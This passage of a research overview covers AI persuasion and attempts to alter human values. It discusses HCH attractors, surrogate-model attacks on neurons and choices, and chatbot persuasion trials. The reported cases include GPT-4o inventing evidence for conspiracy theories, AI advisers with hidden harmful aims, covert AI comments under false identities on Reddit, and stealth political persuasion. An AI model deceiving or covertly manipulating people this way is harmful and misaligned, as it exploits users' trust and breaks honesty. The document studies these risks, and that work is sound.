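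One way round this is to ask what Nora would conclude after far more reflection than any real person has time for. Christiano proposed a precise model of that in *Humans Consulting HCH*. A person answers a question with the help of a machine that replies exactly as that person would. The imitated person can consult such a machine too, and so on, so an enormous tree of copies works on the question together. The name is also recursive, because HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano called the model problematic, but said it was the best precise one he had for a person's "enlightened judgment".

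In 2021 Charlie Steiner, another writer on the forum, asked whether such a tree would reach good answers. In his version, each copy has about two weeks to think, then passes its answer up to the copy that asked. He borrowed the idea of an attractor from the mathematics of changing systems, using it to mean a set of messages where anyone who receives one tends to send another from the set. Very sad messages might be an example, if people who read sad text go on to write it.

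People copy messages imperfectly, so an attractor lasts only if each new person's ordinary reactions restore the pattern. Steiner concluded that a pattern of flashing lights that brainwashed viewers into passing it on would be a terrible attractor. If one viewer got the timing slightly wrong, the next would see only some flashing lights. A conspiracy theory can survive losing half its details at every retelling, because each believer makes up new ones that fit the same suspicion.

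He therefore thought the strongest attractors would look like ordinary human nature, "just turned up to 11". His candidates were a way of framing a problem, a convincing argument for working on something else, a contagious mood, and a joke so funny that people can't help sharing it. The copies could drift into one of these attractors without an enemy, just by being human, and a copy that looked for arguments to change its mind might be especially likely to find one.

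David Udell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, had been thinking about HCH in terms of seizure-inducing lights and their equivalents in text. In the discussion of his 2022 essay *HCH and Adversarial Questions*, Steiner told him that adversarial examples were a somewhat misleading comparison. Steiner argued that adversarial examples are almost impossible to get rid of but probably won't turn up unless somebody searches for them, whereas attractors can turn up without a search, though changing the system may remove them. Udell agreed and said the argument had changed his mind considerably.

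Udell also argued that people must be poor at finding harmful texts, since history has produced so few, and that the copies would be fairly safe if they avoided stranger kinds of search. One reader replied that this protects the copies only if nobody outside is searching for such texts, because a hostile AI could compute a harmless-looking message that led one copy to write a dangerous question for the others. Udell had assumed that no such AI existed yet.

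Steiner was writing about a chain of copies, which differs from one person living through a month. He accepted that a life can also have attractors, but a person carries far more from one day to the next than a copy can put in a message. The central point still seems to apply. A new value can outlast the input that caused it only if the person's own habits, friends and reasoning keep it going. Darrow's Communism depended on the prison and faded after she left. A lasting corruption would probably resemble zeal, resentment or devotion, which people already know how to sustain, so someone watching for bizarre images would not notice it.

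That probably also limits what an attacker could choose. It may be possible to push a loyal person towards fanaticism, but Steiner's argument gives no reason to think that anyone could be made to care above all about the number of paperclips in the world. But this limit disappears if the attacker stays in contact with the person. An AI that talks to someone every day can repair the pattern, so the pattern doesn't need to repair itself.

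### Waiting for philosophy

Dai has become more pessimistic since 2018. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he writes that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Judging by related fields, he thinks this could take several decades, and he wants a long pause in AI development to allow time for it. With a proven method of moral reasoning, an AI could point out the errors in a corrupt argument, much as a calculator can show that a sum is wrong. Forethought's 2026 interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, covered both metaphilosophy and superpersuasion, the ability to change minds much more effectively than the most persuasive humans can.

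This plan is circular. Dai hopes for a solution so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it, but he originally worried that an argument can be extremely convincing and wrong, so universal agreement wouldn't show that the solution was right. A critic made the related point that many people will judge any theory of good reasoning by whether it threatens beliefs they already hold. Changing their minds might then take persuasion that would work equally well for a false theory. Dai claims only "some hope" that people would find a good theory attractive anyway.

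Another correspondent thought Dai was making the problem harder than it is. Someone can feel torn between two ways of reasoning because they don't yet know which is correct, or because neither is correct and they haven't decided which to adopt. The feelings are similar, but more research helps only in the first case. If much of ethics is a matter of deciding, then Nora needs to decide without anyone rigging her decision, which is a more modest requirement than a finished theory of philosophy.

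People who accept that the danger is real also disagree about its size. In the exchange about letters, Dai's opponent put the chance that AI persuasion causes an existential catastrophe at around 1 in 1,000, about a hundredth of the risk from AIs that don't try to do what people want. Dai thought the risk from such AIs was only one to five times the risk from persuasion. The opponent called their own numbers "very fake" but explained why they were low. People would have to choose to use AI for persuasion on a large scale, the AIs would have to be better at persuading than at defending against persuasion, and the damage would have to be bad enough to ruin the whole future.

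## Attacks built on models of the brain and of human choice, 2019 to 2026

Most of the networks used to make those altered pictures were trained only on labelled photographs. Since 2019, other researchers have fitted surrogate models directly to the firing of neurons, brain scans and people's choices.

### Record, fit, search

Researchers record how an animal or a person responds to many ordinary inputs, fit a surrogate model to those responses, and optimise new inputs against the model. They then test the new inputs on real subjects, ideally ones whose data weren't used to fit the model.

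The surrogate for a neuron in the visual system is usually built from a network that already recognises objects. Researchers show the same pictures to the network and to a monkey. The network's internal units respond to each picture x with a list of activity levels, φ(x). A regression then finds a list of weights, w, that makes w·φ(x) match the neuron's firing rate as closely as possible across all the pictures. The optimiser can then compute the gradient of w·φ(x) with respect to the pixels and adjust them to raise this predicted firing rate, much as an attacker adjusts pixels to raise a classifier's loss.

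When the target is a person making choices, the input is a history of rewards or a sequence of cues, and the surrogate model predicts what the person will do next.

### Pictures that drive single neurons

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo at MIT used this method on V4, a middle stage of the visual system, in macaque monkeys. They aimed to make a chosen neuron fire more strongly than it did for hundreds of naturalistic images and, separately, to make one neuron fire while its recorded neighbours stayed quiet (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020, *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*). The computed images did better than the naturalistic ones at both.

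Neurons' responses in such experiments often match the predicted firing rates poorly, although a review, *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, says that they match. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) fitted new surrogates to the V4 recordings. A typical surrogate's predictions had a correlation above 0.6 at 85% of the recording sites for naturalistic images, but at only 38% for the computed images. The surrogate was therefore least reliable on the kind of input that an optimiser finds. The 2019 images could still work because an attacker only needs to know which changes will make a neuron respond more, not exactly how strongly it will respond.

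In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019), Carlos Ponce, Will Xiao and colleagues searched for pictures that made neurons fire strongly, without using a model of the neurons. They used a network that turns any list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. They began with 40 random textures, showed them to a monkey and measured how strongly one site in a later visual area fired at each. They kept the ten that drew the strongest responses, made 30 new pictures by mixing and randomly altering the lists behind the old ones, and repeated this for up to 250 rounds. This black-box search took up to 10,000 presentations over one to three hours, which was possible because the monkey only had to keep looking at the screen.

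Firing rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. In 25 of them, the strongest responses to evolved and natural pictures differed significantly, and the response to the evolved picture was stronger in 24. For a neuron that responded strongly to photographs of monkeys' faces and bodies, the evolved picture was a brown shape topped by a smaller pinkish patch with dark spots. Another site responded slightly more to a natural picture of an animal-care worker in a mask and gown than to an evolved one.

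These pictures are superstimuli for single cells or small groups of cells. But the monkeys only looked at a fixed point while pictures flashed up, so the experiments did not measure their beliefs, choices or desires. Stronger firing in one cell also doesn't determine what an animal sees, because recognition depends on many cells at once.

### From face cells to people's answers

Yuan and colleagues wanted to know whether pictures computed from neurons' responses would also change what people reported seeing. They recorded 22 cells in a face-responsive part of one monkey's brain and fitted a surrogate model to the cells' responses to about 1,000 pictures. Then they altered photographs of human faces until the surrogate predicted the pattern of firing that a monkey's face would produce.

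People recruited online had one second to look at each picture and up to four seconds to answer. With the largest changes, the best version of the method led them to answer "monkey" 64% of the time. Blurring, noise and other ordinary damage to the pictures produced that answer at most 14% of the time. Recordings from one monkey therefore helped change the answers of people who had not been recorded themselves.

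The changes were clearly visible. The most effective method had to alter the pixels by about 27 of 255 brightness levels to succeed half the time with people, while about 1.4 levels were enough for neural networks. Yuan and colleagues note that this comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because they could optimise directly against the networks but not against people.

The surrogate was also less useful than the 64% suggests. Blending in a photograph of a real human face worked better than the surrogate for making a monkey's face look human or random noise look like a face. The method that had misled people 64% of the time produced a monkey-like pattern of firing in the monkeys' cells for only 19% of the pictures.

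### Sentences that raise and lower brain activity

Text seems more likely than a picture of a face to change someone's values. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues tested whether sentences could control activity in the language network, a set of brain regions that respond strongly to language and much less to other things.

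Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. The researchers fitted a surrogate model to predict the average response from the internal activity of GPT2-XL, an early language model. They ran about 1.8 million sentences through the surrogate and kept the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest. "Turin loves me not, nor will" was among the highest, and "We were sitting on the couch" was among the lowest.

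In three new people, the first group of sentences produced a response 85.7% stronger than ordinary sentences did, and the second group produced one 97.5% weaker. In four more people, who saw the different kinds of sentence in separate blocks instead of mixed together, the differences were 12.9% and 56.6%. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

Tuckute and colleagues also tried writing new sentences by using gradients to change a random sentence step by step. In two people, the sentences meant to raise the response did so by 57%, but those meant to lower it failed. Many of the new sentences had turned into something like a list of words, and the surrogate had not been trained on lists.

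The response depended mainly on how unexpected the words were and how well formed the sentence was. It seems to reflect how hard the language network works to process a sentence, rather than how much the sentence matters to the reader. "The doctor says it is cancer" is also six plain words, and it might produce very little response. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a paper on the design of AI models, discusses the same experiment and points out that "the language network is not the whole mind".

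### Adjusting pictures from brain waves

Tuckute and colleagues chose all their sentences before the new participants entered the scanner. A system could also measure a person's brain activity and adjust the input in response. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *MindPilot* with EEG, which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their system shows pictures, compares the EEG response to each with a target pattern, and generates new pictures based on those whose responses came closest.

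Most of the tests used simulated EEG, because collecting real EEG is slow and expensive. Ten people took part in the main human test. Each memorised a target picture and then rated how similar the system's pictures were to it, and the ratings rose over ten rounds. Similarity scores computed from EEG also agreed with people's own ratings, but this analysis covers only six people, because the recordings of the other four were poor. The study's records give no numerical cut-off for excluding someone.

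Another test was meant to improve people's mood. Participants rated how each picture made them feel, from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy), and the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 in ten rounds. This part of the study used only the ratings as feedback, with no EEG, so in effect it showed people more of the pictures they found pleasant, as a feed does.

Li and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They acknowledge that quite different pictures can produce similar EEG signals, and that their system does not account for differences between people.

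In an interview about the V4 experiment, published by Medical Xpress (2019), Bashivan said that a good model of the neurons involved in emotion might one day help to treat disorders such as depression. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* takes a step in that direction by describing images computed to activate models of the human amygdala, a region involved in processing emotion. Even if such images worked perfectly on people, changing a feeling is not the same as changing a value. Someone cheered up by ten pleasant pictures still cares about the same things as before.

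### Twenty-five rewards each

Surrogate models of people's choices predict behaviour directly, without modelling the brain. In the most thorough test, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained programs to steer people in three simple games.

In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares. After each choice they saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. Before each round the program, which the researchers call an adversary, decided whether each square would pay out if the person picked it. The program was meant to make people prefer one of the squares, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't simply assign more to the target.

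The researchers first fitted a surrogate, a recurrent network that keeps a running memory of what has happened so far, to the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. The *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* shows that the network needed only ten units. The adversary was then trained on the surrogate, earning a point whenever the surrogate chose the target. This training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than anyone could run with human players. When real people played, the surrogate tracked each person's choices, and the adversary used its predictions to decide where to put the next rewards.

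The 157 people who faced the adversary chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no bias towards either square. The surrogate model of their choices chose it 76.4% of the time, so people were somewhat harder to steer than the model.

A reward counted towards the 25 even if the person picked the other square and never saw it. The adversary therefore put the target's rewards on rounds when the person would probably choose the target, and used up the other square's rewards on rounds when the person would probably miss them. Suppose it can find 25 rounds on which someone is 90% likely to pick the target. If it puts all the rewards for both squares on those rounds, the person will collect an average of 22.5 from the target and 2.5 from the other square, although each square had 25 rewards.

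Simulated games show how the adversary created such rounds. It often began with a run of rewards on the target, then made them less frequent once the preference had formed, saving some for later. If the player strayed to the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back. With players who tended to try the other square once, get nothing and return to the target, it placed a reward on the other square just after they had gone back.

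The players reasonably preferred the square that had rewarded them more often. The adversary exploited them by choosing which evidence they saw, as a newspaper might by printing true stories about only one party's crimes. A player who learned that both squares held 25 rewards might well change their mind, though the experiment didn't test this.

The comparison with 50% doesn't show how much the fitted surrogate contributed, because a simpler schedule that rewarded choices of the target early on might also have created a preference. In a further simulation, Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. This adversary got Q-learning to choose the target about 73% of the time, but got the surrogate of people to choose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on the surrogate of people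 reached only 55.2% against Q-learning. The attacks transferred badly between the two kinds of learner, so fitting the surrogate to the right kind seems to have mattered a lot.

### Slips and trust

Another game tested self-control. People had to press the space bar when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another. Of the 350 trials, 90% called for a press. The adversary could choose the order of the trials but not the number of each type. It used the same kind of schedule for everyone, without receiving any data on their responses.

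People made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary chose the order of trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the "hold back" trials towards the end, when people were more likely to slip, but it didn't bunch them together, probably because that would have made people more careful. The effect was small, about two extra errors in 350 trials, and the adversary only had to cause errors of any kind.

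In each of the ten rounds of the last game, a trust game, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with a trustee. The researchers tripled the investment, and the trustee, played by the adversary, decided how much to return. They fitted a surrogate to data from 232 people whose trustee had made random repayments, then used it to train two adversaries with different goals.

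One was built to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, especially to people who had invested little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Confidence tricksters use much the same strategy, which the program learned from a surrogate with just three units.

The other adversary tried to make both players' total earnings equal. If someone invests 10 units and keeps 10, the trustee receives 30 and can return 10 to leave both with 20. But if someone invests only 4, they keep 16 and the trustee receives 12, so no repayment can make them equal. So this adversary also repaid generously at first, to encourage larger investments, and later repaid in proportion to what people invested. It left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings than either the random trustee or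 the selfish adversary.

Both adversaries built trust to change how people behaved. Most investors would probably endorse the fair adversary's methods if someone explained them, and object to the selfish one's. The search is the same in both cases, so whether people would endorse the result depends largely on the goal someone gave the program.

### Explanations tuned to steer decisions

In the games, the adversary controlled what happened to people. Li and Yin changed only the explanation of an AI's advice, leaving the advice and the facts the same (*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, NeurIPS 2024).

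Each participant did one of four tasks, such as judging from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI gave a recommendation, along with scores for how much each detail, such as age or education, had counted towards it. Li and Yin used the decisions of 272 people to fit surrogate models, which predicted 65 to 79% of decisions correctly. They then optimised the scores to make a particular decision more likely, while keeping their total in favour of the AI's recommendation.

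The hostile version was designed to make people's decisions unfair, for example by leading them to say that men earned more than $50,000 and women less. In three of the four tasks, new participants who saw these explanations made significantly less fair decisions, by at least one of two measures, than people who saw standard ones. The optimiser started from random numbers and never used the AI that made the recommendation, so the scores didn't explain the AI's reasoning. People still rated them about as transparent and useful as the standard explanations.

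Li and Yin also used the method to help people make better decisions by steering them towards the answer that a combination of human and AI judgement favoured. Accuracy improved in all four tasks except spotting toxic comments, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. Participants didn't notice anything odd about these explanations either.

The hostile explanations changed what people believed about the incomes or criminal records of strangers whose profiles they judged. Li and Yin did not test whether anyone came to care less about treating men and women fairly.

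In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had a language model write explanations defending right and wrong answers to exam-style questions, using 126 combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Among the 205 participants, those who said they were going by the explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 and 4.59 on a seven-point scale). When people relied on their own knowledge instead, their trust scores were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The most convincing explanations tended to cite evidence in a neutral tone, while flattery usually did worse.

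Fan and colleagues call these "adversarial explanation attacks", but they designed the styles by hand and did not optimise them against a model of people. They came closest when they used a language model to rate how trustworthy each explanation seemed, which helped them weed out the weakest. The main comparison was between right and wrong answers, so it shows that people struggled to spot a bad argument on an unfamiliar subject, but not how much the style of a wrong answer increased their trust in it.

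### What it would take to reach values

These surrogates all predict events that happen within seconds or minutes and are easy to record, such as a neuron firing or a person pressing a button. To apply the same method to values, researchers would need many records of people's values changing and of what those people had seen, read or talked about beforehand.

Such records would be hard to collect. If each of the 484 people in the first game made 100 choices, the surrogate had 48,400 examples to learn from, each with a known history of rewards. Adults' values change so slowly that the German studies had to follow people for decades. Suppose one person in 100 changes an important value in a given year. A model that always predicted "no change" would be right 99% of the time but useless to an attacker, because it would give every input the same score.

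The records would also have to measure people's values themselves. If they came from questionnaires, the optimiser would search for inputs that change people's answers, and those answers could change without a change in values, just as most of the confessions in Chinese prisons did not reflect a real change of belief.

The surrogate would then need to predict how people respond to inputs unlike any in its data. Surrogates were weak at this in several of the experiments, including the one on V4 neurons and the one in which sentences turned into word lists. Some of these predictions will improve. Ren and Bashivan found that adversarially trained networks often predicted neurons' responses to computed images much better, and according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, language models that are better at predicting the next word are also better at predicting the brain's response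 to sentences.

As another remedy, Dezfouli and colleagues suggest testing the inputs on people, adding the results to the data, refitting the surrogate and repeating the process. This is practical for a game that takes a few minutes, but with values, each round would have to last months or years to show whether a change had persisted.

Finally, the inputs would have to work on people they weren't optimised for. The sentences and the reward schedules worked on new people, probably because people's brains process language similarly and most people learn from rewards similarly. A person's values depend much more on their own history. A passage of scripture might strengthen one reader's sense of duty and irritate another, and a surrogate fitted to both readers would predict almost no effect.

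An attacker could instead fit a surrogate model to one person, but that takes a lot of data even for responses much simpler than a change in values. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024) fitted separate models to three people's brain responses, using 20 hours of scans made while they listened to speech. Those models predict moment-to-moment activity in small patches of the brain, and the scans contain no record of a value changing.

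People's stated beliefs are a much more practical target than their values, because a researcher can ask thousands of people for their opinion on a policy, show them a text, and ask again a few minutes later.

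## AI persuasion put to the test, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers have run this kind of before-and-after test on tens of thousands of people. Participants typically chat with an AI instructed to change their minds, instead of reading a fixed text, and they rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A control group usually talks to a chatbot about something unrelated, so researchers can subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

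### Conspiracy theories, for and against

In a trial published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Many psychologists had expected facts to have little effect, because they thought people hold such theories to satisfy needs such as feeling in control.

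虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, mentions a flaw once found in the team's analysis of its conspiracy research. The main result has held up in new data, though. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured a 22% fall in conspiracy belief in the first of four new experiments. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, extended the method to events still developing.

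The four new experiments, with 3,996 Americans, also tested whether a chatbot could raise belief in a theory as well as lower it. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for it or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, and the gap between those two effects could easily be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions and almost never refused to promote a theory.

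One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and the participant ended the conversation 99% sure. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, the figure dropped to 10%. The corrections also more than reversed the average rise in belief, and people in the first experiment finished 5.8 points less convinced than when they started.

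The lies make this a cognitive exploit, because nobody would accept a reason they knew was invented. But the exploit acts on beliefs, and those beliefs responded to correction as they should. The corrections came within minutes of the lies, so the experiments don't show how readily people would give up a false belief they had held for a year.

People were bad at noticing the deception and rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than those against them. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it raised belief in conspiracies by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

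Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points on average, but GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points.

The changes in belief did not fully carry over to behaviour. The share of people who said they would post in favour of a theory rose by at most 9 percentage points with any model after conversations that promoted it, and fell by 24 points after conversations that argued against it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe.

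### Elections and the effect of more facts

Voters have often held their views for years, so changing their minds is a harder test than changing opinions on theories people are unsure about. In a study in *Nature*, more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by a little over two points. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points.

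The 3.9-point shift is roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement in 2016 and 2020, but that ratio reflects the weakness of advertisements as much as the strength of chatbots. The researchers measured voting intentions rather than actual votes (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026).

A companion study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, examined why some chatbots are more persuasive than others. The Oxford researcher Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed several hundred political issues with 19 models. Their views moved by about 10 points on average. A conversation was 41 to 52% more effective than a single written message, depending on the model.

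Personal tailoring made little difference here, though many people have feared it since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used data from millions of Facebook profiles. The researchers gave some models information about a person's background or starting opinion, and trained others to use it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, describes the effect as small compared with those of model size, further training and the choice of rhetorical strategy. Chatbots may still gain from responding to the individual. In the 2024 conspiracy trial, GPT-4 replied to the particular evidence each person had given, which a message written in advance can't do.

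The chatbots' most effective strategy was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, a summary by the London School of Economics, reports that the more information the chatbots gave, the less accurate that information tended to be. Extra training for persuasion made some models up to 51% more convincing.

In one form of that training, a reward model predicted which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. This is much like the attack Christiano worked through in his debate with Dai, with the reward model as a surrogate for the listener, and it is the closest these trials came to optimising text against a model of people. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. They seem to have worked largely by getting the models to give more information,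 so the search doesn't appear to have found a strange new weakness.

### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far between AI and people who are good at persuasion, a harder test than beating an advertisement or an average person. It covers 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions with either an AI or a human, and weren't told which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

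To find strong human competitors, the researchers ran a four-round tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, had paid research time, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 persuasion conversations in their careers.

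| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. No individual in any group clearly outperformed the AI.

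Another experiment measured behaviour. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was slightly more than three times the canvassers' in this later version of the study, and nearly three times in the first. Participants gave away real money, but donating part of an unexpected pound is much easier than changing a monthly budget.

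Changing people's opinions and getting them to act also seem to require different methods. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested chatbots on 14,779 British adults, who could sign real petitions or donate to a cause. The chatbots had sizeable effects on both. But Hackenburg and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that study, note that the chatbots' effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act.

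In September 2026 the researchers contacted their participants again. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions a second time, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. The small change in opinion that lasted is hard to explain as politeness to the researchers, but most of the change faded.

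### What happened when the AI slowed down

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made the AI roughly match the debaters' message length and reply time. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The AI seems to have won by giving people far more to consider than a human can type. If it had been exploiting a hidden weakness in people's minds, the limits should have mattered much less, because the text equivalent of an adversarial image would presumably be a few well-chosen words, which would fit in a 50-word message.

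The number of factual claims supports this explanation. The AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they changed people's opinions. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. But the limits changed the length, speed and content of the messages together, and the researchers did not vary the number of claims separately. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for an effect of volume than for an effect of factual claims in particular.

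It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little support, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents. In that last case, the AI would be using a mild cognitive exploit, because few people would be happy to learn that the number of arguments alone had changed their minds.

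False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and how much people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. A person can reason carefully from 37 claims and still reach a false conclusion if they can't check any of them during the conversation.

### Hidden motives

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether AI advisers with hidden instructions to promote a harmful option could sway people. The 233 participants faced invented financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial cases, these advisers led people to switch to a harmful option about 61% of the time. With a neutral adviser, the figure was 28% in the paper's main results and 36% in its abstract. For emotional problems, such as handling a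 conflict, the figures were 42% with the manipulative advisers and 13% with a neutral one.

Another adviser had the same hidden aims plus a set of established manipulation techniques, such as guilt and false urgency, but it did no better. As in the debating experiments, the researchers found no technique that worked much better than ordinary persuasion. Most participants considered the manipulative advisers helpful. Real shoppers might be harder to mislead, though, because the participants had nothing real at stake and no one else to consult.

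Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted AI-written comments there over several months, some under false identities such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Gülen (2025) reports in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade* that these comments changed more minds than human comments did. A draft of the study put their success rate at three to six times that of human comments.

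The users had not agreed to take part, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some people had discussed painful experiences, thinking they were talking to a fellow victim. After moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers withdrew the draft and decided not to publish.

Outsiders can't examine the experiment's full data, which limits what anyone can learn from it. The draft reports how often users publicly awarded a comment the forum's mark for changing their view, but this doesn't show how far a view moved or how long the change lasted. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have also already asked to hear the other side.

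### Eight weeks of quiet argument

People usually use chatbots for their own tasks, and politics may never come up. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under these conditions with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

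The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden arguments would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and the open conversation to about the 64th. When Kalla converted the effects to a question with two answers, they were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

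This is the closest any trial has come to the disguised attack Dai feared. The small effect suggests that an AI needs regular access to a person and that the person also has to spend time on the subject. If a chatbot kept bringing up the minimum wage while someone was trying to plan a holiday, they would soon notice that it was trying to persuade them.

The result doesn't rule out stronger hidden persuasion. The chatbot followed instructions, and no optimiser adjusted its arguments to each user's reactions over the eight weeks. People also answer questions about an open conversation while it is fresh in their minds, whereas some of the hidden arguments might have been weeks old. People may seldom ask chatbots about economic policy, but Sharma and colleagues found users asking Claude for moral verdicts on their partners. Those conversations would give a chatbot with hidden aims more opportunity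 to persuade.

### Why so little shows up outside the laboratory

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an earlier study that Kalla worked on with Zhongren Chen, separated persuasion into two steps, getting people's attention and then changing their minds. Most trials pay participants to read the messages, so they measure only the second step.

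Getting people's attention seems hard. Huxiu (虎嗅网) mentions a case where only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how American campaigns experimented with AI text messages in 2026, partly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the economist Tadepalli (2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

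As a rough calculation, suppose a campaign texted a million voters and got the same response. 17,000 people would reply, and 1,700 to 3,400 would stay for an hour. If those conversations worked as well as Kalla's open one, with a shift of 21 percentage points, the campaign would win over 357 to 714 people, fewer than one for every 1,000 voters it texted. If the effect then faded as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, only about 50 to 100 of them would still hold the new view ten months later.

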